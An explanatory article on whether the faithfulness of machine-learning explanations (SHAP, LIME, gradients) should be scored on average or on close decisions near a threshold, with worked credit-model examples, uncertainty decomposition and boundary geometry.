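# Whether explanation faithfulness should be measured on close decisions or on average

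## What faithfulness, margin and an average score are

An explanation of a machine-learning model's decision is an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular input, such as which words led a classifier to label a review negative or which entries on a form led a credit model to refuse a loan. The explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what the model actually relied on. This matters whenever someone acts on the explanation. A developer who wants to stop a model from using an irrelevant feature needs to know which feature it is using. A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the rules as requiring those reasons to be faithful to the model behind the refusal.

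Researchers usually score an explanation method on every input in a test set and report the mean. Clear-cut inputs tend to outnumber borderline ones, so the mean mostly reflects how well the method explains clear-cut decisions. That leaves open how well the method explains decisions that could easily have gone the other way, and whether it should be judged on those.

### Feature attribution and a loan model

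Most of the measurements concern feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Methods differ in how they arrive at the numbers:

- Gradient methods take the slope of the output with respect to each feature, that is, how fast the output moves when the feature changes slightly.
- Integrated Gradients averages that slope along a straight line from a reference input (an all-black image, for instance) to the actual input, and multiplies it by the change in the feature.
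- LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results.
- SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change in output when it joins.

Many of these methods aim at additivity. If $f$ is the model's output, $x$ the input, $x'$ the reference and $\phi_i$ the number for feature $i$, then Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the target as

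$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The contributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output. Raw gradients do not in general have this property.

A small invented credit model shows what such an explanation looks like. Its form follows one that Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe at the bank Wells Fargo in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. There, a model estimates the probability of default, the lender declines anyone above a chosen threshold, and the explanation divides the gap between the declined applicant and an approved one among the features. They prefer to divide it in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, a scale on which an even chance is 0 and probabilities near 0 and 1 are spread out. The invented model estimates repayment instead of default, so positive numbers favour approval. It adds five contributions,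 measured from a reference applicant whose log-odds are 0.

| Feature | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Existing debt | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Income | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Time in current job | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Recent credit applications | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Total (log-odds) | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of repayment | 0.989 | 0.622 |

The probabilities come from $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the total. The lender approves applicants whose total is above 0, so it approves both. All five of A's features favor approval. For B, two features add a combined 2.4 and the other three subtract a combined 1.9.

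Because this model only adds, we know that the correct explanation is the column of five numbers. SHAP and Integrated Gradients return exactly those numbers when applied to the log-odds with the same reference applicant. For a deep network, the correct explanation isn't known, so researchers need indirect tests of faithfulness.

### Plausibility, stability and agreement

Plausibility is one of three properties that are easy to mistake for faithfulness. It is how well an explanation matches what people find reasonable, regardless of how the model made its decision. A loan officer who reads that an applicant was rejected for heavy debt will probably find the explanation reasonable, even if the model ignored debt and used the postcode.

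*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses a thought experiment to separate faithfulness from how convincing an explanation is. A system explains a classifier's output by highlighting random content words in the text when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the classifier at the right moments and do better at their task. But the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings of explanations nor measured improvements in users' decisions provide any evidence about faithfulness.

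Stability is how little an explanation changes when the method is rerun or the input changes slightly. One formal version requires a constant $L$ such that the explanations $\phi$ satisfy $\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$ for every pair of inputs. A method that gave every loan applicant the same list of reasons would meet this requirement with $L = 0$ but would be wrong about most of them. Researchers also often treat instability as evidence of unfaithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace that practice to the assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. When that assumption fails and the model uses different features on two similar inputs, a faithful explanation has to change too.

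Agreement is the similarity between the explanations that different methods give for the same model and input. Explanations can differ without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey use the example of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both answers are correct because they explain changes from different starting points. Agreement is also weak evidence that explanations are correct, because two methods can share a flaw.

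### From one input to one published number

The common tests of faithfulness remove features and watch the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two of them in the form that much later work has adopted. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original answer, and let $T_k$ be the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest. Then

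$$\text{Comp}_k(x) = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } T_k), \qquad \text{Suff}_k(x) = p(x) - p(T_k \text{ alone}).$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls when the top features are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how much the output falls when only the top features are kept, so a low value is good. The two test different claims, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that they can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

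Both depend on $k$, and no value of $k$ is obviously right. The usual remedy is to try several and average:

$$\text{Comp}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \text{Comp}_k(x),$$

where $K$ is the number of values tried. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words. The result goes by the name of area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, remove features one by one until none is left, and work through a model simple enough to check by hand. Its output is $0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$, which is 1.0 when every feature equals 1. Removing the features from the largest weight down lowers the output by 0.4, then by 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in total, and the mean of those four drops is 0.75. For sufficiency they run the removals in the opposite order, least important first. The drops are then 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, with a mean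 of 0.5.

So far the score belongs to one input. The second average runs over the $n$ inputs in the test set $D$:

$$\text{Comp}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in D} \text{Comp}(x).$$

Papers report this average score in their results tables. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) averages over removal steps and over the dataset in a single formula, though it records only whether each removal changes the predicted label, not how far the probability drops. *DocXEval* (2026), a recent evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, also averages over removal steps and then over the dataset.

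A score of this kind means little without a random baseline, which is the score for the same number of features picked at random from the same input. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found a mean comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME and 0.129 for a method based on attention weights (internal numbers that set how much each word counts), against 0.058 for random choice. The attention method was less faithful than LIME by this measure, but its explanations were more plausible. They more closely matched the passages that human annotators had marked in the same reviews, scoring 0.417 to LIME's 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

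The second average also weights every input equally, which means that it weights groups of inputs by their size. If a share $w$ of the test set consists of close decisions, then

$$\text{Comp}(D) = w\,\text{Comp}(\text{close}) + (1-w)\,\text{Comp}(\text{clear}).$$

Suppose one input in ten is close, and explanations score 0.60 on the clear inputs and 0.10 on the close ones. The mean is then 0.55. If the explanations of close decisions became worthless and scored 0, the mean would fall only to 0.54. A narrow confidence interval around the mean doesn't rule out low scores on close inputs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) reports that AOPC scores for image explanations varied widely from one image to the next, even though the large sample made the confidence intervals around the mean scores very narrow.

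Faithfulness does not have to be averaged over inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading it by region of the input space, down to single inputs, so that people could rely on a method where it works. Grading it by how close the model's decisions are requires a definition of a close decision.

### Margin, threshold and confidence

The operating threshold is the score at which a system's decision changes. Its owner chooses it, and it need not be a probability of 0.5. The margin of a decision is the distance of the model's score from that threshold. In log-odds, with $\tau$ for the threshold probability,

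$$m(x) = \left|\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} - \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,\right|.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ the second term is 0, so applicant A has a margin of 4.5 and applicant B has a margin of 0.5. A close, or borderline, decision is one with a small margin, and the cutoff for "small" is a convention.

Confidence is the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. With two possible answers and a threshold of 0.5, confidence and margin rank decisions in the same order. At other thresholds, the two rankings can differ. A cautious lender might require a repayment probability of 0.9, which is 2.2 in log-odds. A still passes, now with a margin of 2.3, while B fails by 1.7. A third applicant at exactly 0.9 has a margin of zero, even though the model is 90 percent confident of repayment.

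The choice of scale also matters, because the same 0.01 rise in probability is worth 0.04 in log-odds when it goes from 0.50 to 0.51 and 2.4 when it goes from 0.989 to 0.999. Margins also depend on calibration, which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) takes its reference applicants from a band of passing applicants with a fixed width in calibrated log-odds, and notes that recalibrating the model can change who falls inside the band.

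With more than two answers, the natural margin is the gap between the top two. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021), which is about choosing examples for people to label, lists this gap and low confidence as separate ways of finding uncertain inputs. The two measures can differ a good deal. Confidence is 0.50 both when the probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, which is a near tie, and when they are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, where one answer clearly leads.

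### Close inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A decision can also be uncertain because the model had little to learn from, and this has no fixed connection with the margin. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) sets out the standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise that more data would not remove, as with a coin toss, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge. Its example of the second is someone who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. That person may be as unsure as before a coin toss, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

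The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) gives the arithmetic in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even chance. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models' predictions is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is epistemic. If two models both give an applicant a repayment probability of 0.5, the total is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the averaged prediction is still 0.5, so the average alone doesn't distinguish this case from the first. The total is also still 1 bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so 0.92 bits are epistemic.

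An input can therefore be close and still familiar. If thousands of past applicants resembled B and 62 percent of them repaid, B is a close case but a familiar one, and more records of the same kind will not widen the margin. Mukhoti and colleagues created a similar case with images by adding ambiguous handwritten digits to a standard dataset. Their classifier spread its probability over several labels for these digits, but a separate estimate of familiarity gave them scores similar to those of ordinary training images.

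A model can also be confident about inputs far from its training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and block negative ones. They proved that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor pushes the network's confidence in some answer towards 1, because such a network is linear far from the data and its scores keep growing with distance. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have limits. If the loan model's income term were linear, an income a hundred times larger than any in the lender's records would likewise produce a very large margin. But unfamiliar inputs do not always look clear to a model. When Mukhoti and colleagues ran digit classifiers on pictures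 of clothing, the outputs ranged from confident to undecided, and differed between models trained on the same data.

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty need care. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which all the training examples come from one region and the prediction concerns another. Adding examples from the first region never reduces the uncertainty, but a single example from the second removes it. Young also proves that, under some training regimes, disagreement among models can shrink to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive.

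In practice the two kinds of estimate are hard to separate. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five models on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested them on a mixture of similar photographs and pictures of house numbers. The epistemic estimate rose along with the aleatoric one, and it was not systematically higher for the house numbers, which the models had never seen. So a study that sorts its test inputs by disagreement among models may be sorting them partly by margin.

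## Three positions: the average, the close decisions, or another way of sorting cases

Researchers can score an explanation method on every test input, only on the close decisions, or on inputs grouped in some other way, such as by how unfamiliar they are to the model. Averaging over every input is standard practice, but few papers defend it. Published arguments against the average are easier to find, though many come from people concerned about demographic groups. The view that faithfulness should be judged on close decisions is mostly implicit, and its strongest version draws on work on related questions.

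### The case for close decisions

Suppose a bank is choosing between two explanation methods. It tests both on 900 clear decisions and 100 close ones, scoring faithfulness from 0 to 1.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 clear decisions | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 100 close decisions | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average over all 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.818 |

If the bank goes by the average, it chooses method 1. It gains 0.08 on the clear decisions, which both methods explain well, and loses 0.40 on the close ones. The choice also depends on how many close decisions happen to be in the test set. If their share is $w$, method 1 has the higher average only while

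$$0.08\,(1-w) > 0.40\,w,$$

which means while fewer than one decision in six is close. With 200 close decisions in the thousand, the averages would be 0.80 and 0.816, and the bank would choose method 2, although neither the methods nor the model had changed.

A significance test does not help, because it also compares averages. *CASE* (2025), which introduces a method for explaining image classifiers, follows a common procedure. It removes the 5 percent of regions that each method ranks as most important, records the fall in the model's confidence, and compares the mean falls with a paired t-test. If the bank did the same with its scores, and every decision scored exactly its group's figure, the difference between the methods would have a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.144. Over 1,000 decisions, that gives a t-value of about 7, when 2 is usually enough for significance. The bank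 would be very confident that method 1 is better on average, and a larger test set with the same mix of groups would make it more confident.

The best method can change with the mix of cases in real data too. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) used a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They split the test cases into two populations, putting about three quarters of the lower earners and a quarter of the higher earners in the first. They scored four methods for consistency, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Anchors, which explains a decision with a rule that covers it, scored highest in the first population (0.934), while SHAP scored highest in the second (0.885).

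This evidence is weaker than it looks, because neither population consisted of close decisions and the ranking reflects rounding as well as the method. SHAP's consistency is perfect in theory, but it scored lower here because Dasgupta and colleagues rounded its numbers so that the same explanation would recur often enough to test.

For a direct argument against relying on the average, the best source is Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They studied methods that explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one to imitate it, and they measured fidelity, which is how well the imitation matches the original. Their four datasets covered income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21 percent lower than the average, and they conclude that the average overestimates the quality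 of explanations for some groups. One of the measures they propose is the largest shortfall of any group:

$$\Delta = \max_j \left[\,F(\text{all inputs}) - F(\text{group } j)\,\right],$$

where $F$ is the mean fidelity. Applied to the bank's scores, it gives 0.45 for method 1 and 0.018 for method 2. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) also compares mean scores between groups, and warns that a doctor could make systematically worse decisions for one group of patients because their explanations are worse. The groups in both papers come from attributes such as sex and race. The same arithmetic works for groups defined by margin, but someone still has to show that close decisions are a badly served group.

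Jacovi and Goldberg give a general reason to expect that some inputs will always have bad explanations. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it leaves information out. If there are fewer possible explanations than ways for the model to reach a decision, then two different ways must share an explanation, which cannot describe both accurately. Researchers who look for an input where a method's explanation is unfaithful should therefore expect to find one. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep looking for such counterexamples in one method after another. They want a graded measure that lets people say when a method is faithful enough to use.

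They suggest two ways to grade faithfulness. One is by model and task, since an explanation method might be good enough for movie-review sentiment but not for question answering. The other is by region of the input space.

Margin is an obvious candidate for defining such regions, because any system that compares a score with a threshold already has it. Jacovi and Goldberg do not propose it, though, and leave the formal definition to other researchers as an open challenge. Their argument also does not show where the badly explained inputs are, so these could all be far from the threshold.

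Research on how language models express confidence already uses a score that keeps common cases from dominating. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models sound as confident as their internal signals indicate they are. The standard score sorts a model's responses into bands of internal confidence, averages within each band, and gives every band equal weight. Gani and colleagues had to modify it because confidence often stayed within a narrow range, so many bands could be empty or nearly empty. Their version still averages over the confidence scale, so a crowded part of the scale gets no extra weight. If the bank treated its clear and close decisions as two equally weighted bands, method 1 would score 0.65 and method 2 would score 0.81.

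In lending, Shanklin and colleagues argue for explaining a refusal by comparing the applicant with someone near the decision boundary. A refusal notice is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short of qualifying, and a comparison with a very strong applicant does that less well. This argument is about whom to compare the applicant with, and it applies to applicants who missed by a wide margin as much as to those who nearly qualified, so it doesn't support scoring close decisions in particular.

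### The case for the average

Most papers use the average without arguing for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, uses the same double average as Sun and colleagues. Shanklin and colleagues say that the way of combining results needs a justification, but they are discussing results from several alterations of one input, and in their lending case they leave the justification for future work. Their framework does not cover averaging over inputs.

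Dasgupta and colleagues come closest to stating what the average is for. They define a local score for each input and a global score as its expected value over the inputs that arise in practice. The average is therefore the faithfulness someone should expect from the explanation of a decision picked at random from the system's ordinary workload, which a bank or a regulator could sensibly want to know. Measuring this requires a test set that resembles the workload, so Dasgupta and colleagues advise checking faithfulness again on the population where a method will be used.

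If each score in the bank example is read as the chance that an applicant receives the right reasons, method 1 gives the right reasons to 850 of the 1,000 applicants and method 2 to 818. Switching to method 2 helps 40 close applicants and harms 72 clear ones. Anyone who prefers method 2 therefore has to argue that the right reasons are worth more than 1.8 times as much to a close applicant as to a clear one, which may well be true.

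The average also has the smallest sampling error, because it uses all the data. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.02 for a mean over 1,000 decisions and about 0.06 for a mean over 100. A margin of 0.06 would not obscure the gap between 0.40 and 0.80, but many real differences between methods are smaller, and getting enough close decisions to detect them becomes a practical problem.

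Another advantage of the average is that nobody can change it by redrawing the groups. A score for close decisions depends on the cutoff for "close", and a method's developers might try several cutoffs and publish the most flattering result. Research on medical models suggests how much the choice of groups can matter. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined the detection of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Among groups defined by patients' records, the largest disparity was for Black patients, for whom accuracy was 0.03 below average. When the researchers instead searched the data for groups, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across them. Some of that range may come from differences in how common the condition was, and the study is about accuracy, not explanations.

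This objection is weaker against grouping by margin than against most other groupings. Margin is a single number, so researchers choose only where to cut it, and they can report results for several cuts. The average also depends on a choice, since whoever assembles the test set decides how many close decisions it contains.

The last argument for the average is that it includes confident mistakes. Suppose the bank's model is well calibrated, with an average confidence of 97 percent on the 900 clear decisions and 60 percent on the 100 close ones. We should expect 27 mistakes among the clear decisions and 40 among the close ones. A test restricted to close decisions would not measure the explanations of 27 of the 67 mistakes. A developer may most want to understand those 27, because a model that is confidently wrong may be relying on a feature it should ignore. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that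 explanation methods should work for incorrect predictions just as they do for correct ones.

But these cases barely affect the average. The 27 confident mistakes make up 2.7 percent of the test set, so a method whose explanations were worthless on all of them would lose at most 0.027. Someone worried about confident mistakes has a reason to reject a test on close decisions alone and to want more than the average.

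### Sorting by cost, worst score or unfamiliarity

One alternative is to weight each decision by what is at stake. If $c(x)$ is the cost of a wrong explanation for input $x$, and $F(x)$ is the faithfulness score, the weighted score is

$$F_c = \frac{\sum_x c(x)\,F(x)}{\sum_x c(x)}.$$

The ordinary average sets $c$ to 1 for every case. A test on close decisions alone sets it to 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Neither is likely to match how much each case actually matters in a particular system.

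US credit law sorts cases by outcome. Lenders must give reasons for refusing hopeless applications as well as near misses and, as Shanklin and colleagues describe the rules, for certain unfavourable changes for existing customers. A test designed around this duty would include every refusal, whatever its margin, and leave out the approvals. It would be hard to decide how much weight to give a bad explanation, because an applicant who wastes a year fixing the wrong problem and a lender who misses a fault in its model will judge the harm differently.

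Another option is to look at the inputs with the worst scores, which requires no theory about where explanations fail. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue for doing this alongside the average when evaluating circuits. A circuit is a part of a neural network that supposedly carries out one narrow task, and researchers use it to explain how the whole network does that task. To test a circuit, they replace the signals from the rest of the network with signals from a different input and check whether the output stays the same. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured the change in output with KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They tested a million pairs of inputs on each of three circuits.

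| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Completing the description of a function in code | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Giving a later year than the one in the text | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

On the first task, the worst pairs often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The main attraction of this approach is that it can find groups, such as "romantic objects", that people would be unlikely to define for testing in advance.

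The third task shows that a search for the worst scores can turn up inputs on which the measure can get large, even though the explanation there may be acceptable. The network is given a sentence about something that lasted from one year to another and has to supply the last two digits of the second year. The worst pairs combined a sentence with a starting year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, and a replacement input with a year such as 01, which leaves nearly all of them. The two distributions have the most room to differ on these pairs. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's most likely answer was the same as the network's.

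Nobody knows which inputs have the worst scores until they have computed and tested the explanations, so users can't directly use this way of sorting to decide which new explanations to distrust. Margin, however, is available as soon as the model has made its prediction, and so are estimates of epistemic uncertainty if the system is set up to produce them.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses such estimates to decide whether a person should get an explanation and, if so, what kind.

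| Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| High | Any | No ordinary explanation, only a statement that the model lacks training for this case |
| Low | High | A counterfactual, which shows a similar case with a different outcome |
| Low | Low | A feature attribution from SHAP |

Zhu and colleagues reason that an explanation describes the model, and the model represents the world poorly where it had little data. Where data are plentiful but the classes overlap, a small change to the input can alter the prediction. A feature attribution there may need many features and be hard to read, but there should be a similar case with a different outcome. Where data are plentiful and the classes are well separated, they expect attributions to be short and stable.

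In the previous section's loan example, applicant A would get a feature attribution. Applicant B, a close case, would get a counterfactual if the lender had seen thousands of similar people. Someone with an income a hundred times larger than any on record would get neither. The scheme therefore separates close cases from unfamiliar ones, which a single category of "uncertain" inputs would combine.

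Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on ten small tabular datasets, with a classifier that predicts from the seven most similar training examples. They first checked whether counterfactuals are closer when aleatoric uncertainty is higher. The rank correlation between uncertainty and distance was negative on all ten datasets, from −0.45 to −0.89, when they estimated uncertainty from the labels of nearby training examples. When they estimated it from a collection of decision trees, the correlation was mostly weaker, and it was positive on two datasets (0.15 and 0.30). The strong correlation with the first estimate follows partly from how that estimate is defined, because if the examples around an input have conflicting labels, an example with a different label must be nearby.

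Zhu and colleagues then measured how much SHAP attributions changed under small changes to the input. When they estimated aleatoric uncertainty from nearby labels, attributions were less stable at higher uncertainty on seven datasets and more stable on three. Two of those three exceptions reversed when they removed the 30 percent of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty. On a wine dataset, the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and instability went from −0.31 to 0.52, so unfamiliar cases may have obscured a link between closeness and instability there. With the estimate from decision trees, however, removing the unfamiliar cases lowered the correlation on a breast cancer dataset from 0.36 to 0.07.

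The evidence for withholding explanations is weaker. Zhu and colleagues plot how many explanations each cutoff would reject and show two examples in which the explanation of a very unfamiliar input makes little sense. They do not compare the quality of the rejected explanations with that of the rest.

More importantly, they did not measure faithfulness, which is a different property from stability or distance. An explanation can accurately describe what a model relied on even if the model had no good basis for relying on it, as may happen with unfamiliar inputs. Telling the user that the model lacks data is useful in that situation, but it doesn't show that the withheld explanation was unfaithful. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) does report a link between epistemic uncertainty and unfaithfulness.

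The counterfactuals could also mislead users. Zhu and colleagues choose the nearest training example whose recorded label differs from the model's prediction for the input, but they do not require the model to give that example a different prediction. Where the classes overlap, the model will sometimes misclassify the example and predict the same class for both. The user would then see a contrast that the model does not make. Under this scheme, close decisions would still need a faithfulness test, but one for counterfactuals.

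### Where the positions part

If explanation methods did equally well on close and clear decisions, the average would match the score on close decisions, and the bank could use either. The choice between them therefore depends largely on whether close decisions are harder to explain. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) gives a geometric reason to think that some are. Many methods describe how the model behaves in a small area around the input, and such a description can mislead near a complicated stretch of the decision boundary. Explanations are more consistent near a smoother boundary. The argument doesn't show that all close decisions are harder to explain, because a decision can also be close to a straight boundary.

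The positions also differ over whether the bank's 0.90 and 0.40 are on the same scale. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), competent deepfake detectors gave fakes a probability near 1, which compressed any score based on changes in that probability. Those scores ranked the detectors in the opposite order from every other measure. The researchers switched to a rank correlation, which measures whether removing the regions marked as important changes the output most, whatever the size of the change. If a similar distortion affects the bank's scores, the gap between clear and close decisions could come from the measure. The comparison of 0.40 with 0.80 is safer, because both methods explained the same 100 decisions.

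*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated runs of SHAP on the same model, separating uncertain predictions (probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) from confident ones (at most 0.1 or at least 0.9). Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more from run to run. But the feature rankings for confident predictions sometimes varied as much as a random baseline, and on one dataset they could vary more than those for uncertain predictions. Because the study measured stability, it doesn't settle which group has the more faithful explanations.

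People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about which cases most need oversight, and so about how much a close decision should count. A bank whose staff review only borderline applications has reason to count close decisions far more than 1.8 times as heavily as clear ones, and to choose method 2. A developer looking for confident mistakes has no such reason to favor close decisions or method 2.

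## Whether a decision near the boundary is harder to explain in principle

The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the operating threshold. Whether decisions near it are harder to explain depends on whether the explanation is about the model's score for an input or about the decision, meaning which side of the boundary the input falls on.

### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

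Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give a small example in which the two targets have different explanations. A system has three yes-or-no features and computes the score

$$\hat{Y} = A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3.$$

The model approves anyone who scores at least 1. Someone with all three features scores 22, and SHAP credits 6 points to $A_1$, 6 to $A_2$ and 10 to $A_3$. This is a reasonable account of the score, but $A_3$ can never change the decision, because it adds nothing unless $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either of those is enough for approval on its own. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues apply SHAP to the decision instead, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, $A_1$ and $A_2$ get ½ each and $A_3$ gets 0.

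A score of 22 is far above a threshold of 1. If the system's owner raised the threshold to 20, the decision would be close. The attributions for the score would still be 6, 6 and 10, but removing any one feature would now reverse the decision, because no pair of features scores more than 11. The credit that SHAP gives to $A_3$ is therefore more misleading about the clear decision than about the close one.

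Even when SHAP is applied to the decision, it can give a weight of 0 to a feature whose removal reverses that decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct another system in which this happens because the feature's positive and negative effects cancel when SHAP averages over the orders in which features are added. They prefer to list the sets of features whose removal reverses the decision, leaving out any set that contains a smaller one that also reverses it. They found six such sets for one applicant whom a simulated lender refused. An average loan amount would have been enough for approval, and so would an average income combined with an average length of credit history.

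An explanation that lists a set of features whose removal would reverse the decision can be simpler for close decisions. In the invented loan model with applicants A and B, removing a feature means setting its contribution to 0. B passes by 0.5 and has two such sets, because removing either payment history or income alone reverses the decision. A passes by 4.5 and has only one, which contains all five features, because any one of them keeps the total above 0. The pattern is likely to be the opposite with Anchors, which explains a decision by a rule that must preserve the decision while the features outside the rule vary. If almost any change would reverse a very close decision, the rule must list most of the features, and it then covers hardly any other applicants.

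### Straight boundaries

In a linear model, an explanation should report the same weights however far the input is from the boundary. If the score is $w \cdot x + b$, the boundary is flat, and its normal vector (the direction at right angles to it) is the same everywhere. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, call this vector the only faithful explanation of a linear classification. Other directions may also raise the score, but the normal is the shortest way across the boundary. The gradient and the averaged gradient inside Integrated Gradients both give this vector, up to scale, for every input, so someone who barely qualifies for a loan gets the same vector as someone who qualifies easily.

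Contributions do differ between applicants, because they also depend on how far each applicant is from the reference. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) trained logistic regressions, which are linear in log-odds, on three datasets. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by the model's weights. Gradients matched the weights' ranking perfectly, and LIME had an average rank correlation of at least 0.976. SHAP's correlations were 0.166, −0.073 and 0.272.

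Potyka and colleagues count this as a failure of SHAP, but much of the gap may come from comparing answers to different questions. For example, a feature with a large weight contributes nothing for an applicant whose value for that feature equals the reference value. Either way, the explanation is no harder to get right at one distance from the boundary than at another.

### When the gradient misses the boundary

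Most neural networks aren't linear, but many are linear in patches. As long as none of a ReLU network's units switches on or off, its output is a weighted sum of the input features. Each pattern of active units therefore defines a region $P$ of the input space in which

$$f(x) = w_P \cdot x + b_P.$$

The gradient at an input is the $w_P$ of its own region. If the nearest part of the decision boundary lies in another region with different weights, the gradient may not be normal to it. Wang and colleagues point out that the gradient is then normal to the boundary that would exist if the input's own region extended indefinitely, and that there may be no real boundary there.

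To see how this can happen, suppose a lender scores each applicant by the lower of two numbers,

$$s(u,v) = \min(3u,\; 2+v),$$

where $u$ is payment history and $v$ is income, and approves anyone who scores above 0. A ReLU network can compute this exactly. An applicant with $u=2$ and $v=1$ scores 3. The gradient there is (0, 1), because a small change in income alters the score and a small change in payment history does not. That is a correct description of the score. But the nearest boundary point is $u=0$, $v=1$, which is two units away in payment history, whereas income would have to fall by three units to reverse the decision.

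A closer applicant, with $u=0.5$ and $v=1$, scores 1.5 and has the same nearest boundary point. The gradient at this applicant's position is (3, 0), which correctly identifies payment history. In this model, the gradient describes the nearby boundary correctly for the close applicant but not for the clear one.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound that points the same way. Let $x'$ be the closest boundary point to $x$, let $n$ be the normal vector there, and let $g(x)$ be the gradient at $x$. If, around $x$, the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved, then

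$$\lVert n - g(x) \rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The gradient is therefore a good guide to the boundary when $\lambda$ times the distance is small. The bound doesn't show that explanations of distant inputs are bad. In a linear model, for example, $\lambda$ is 0, so explanations are perfect at any distance.

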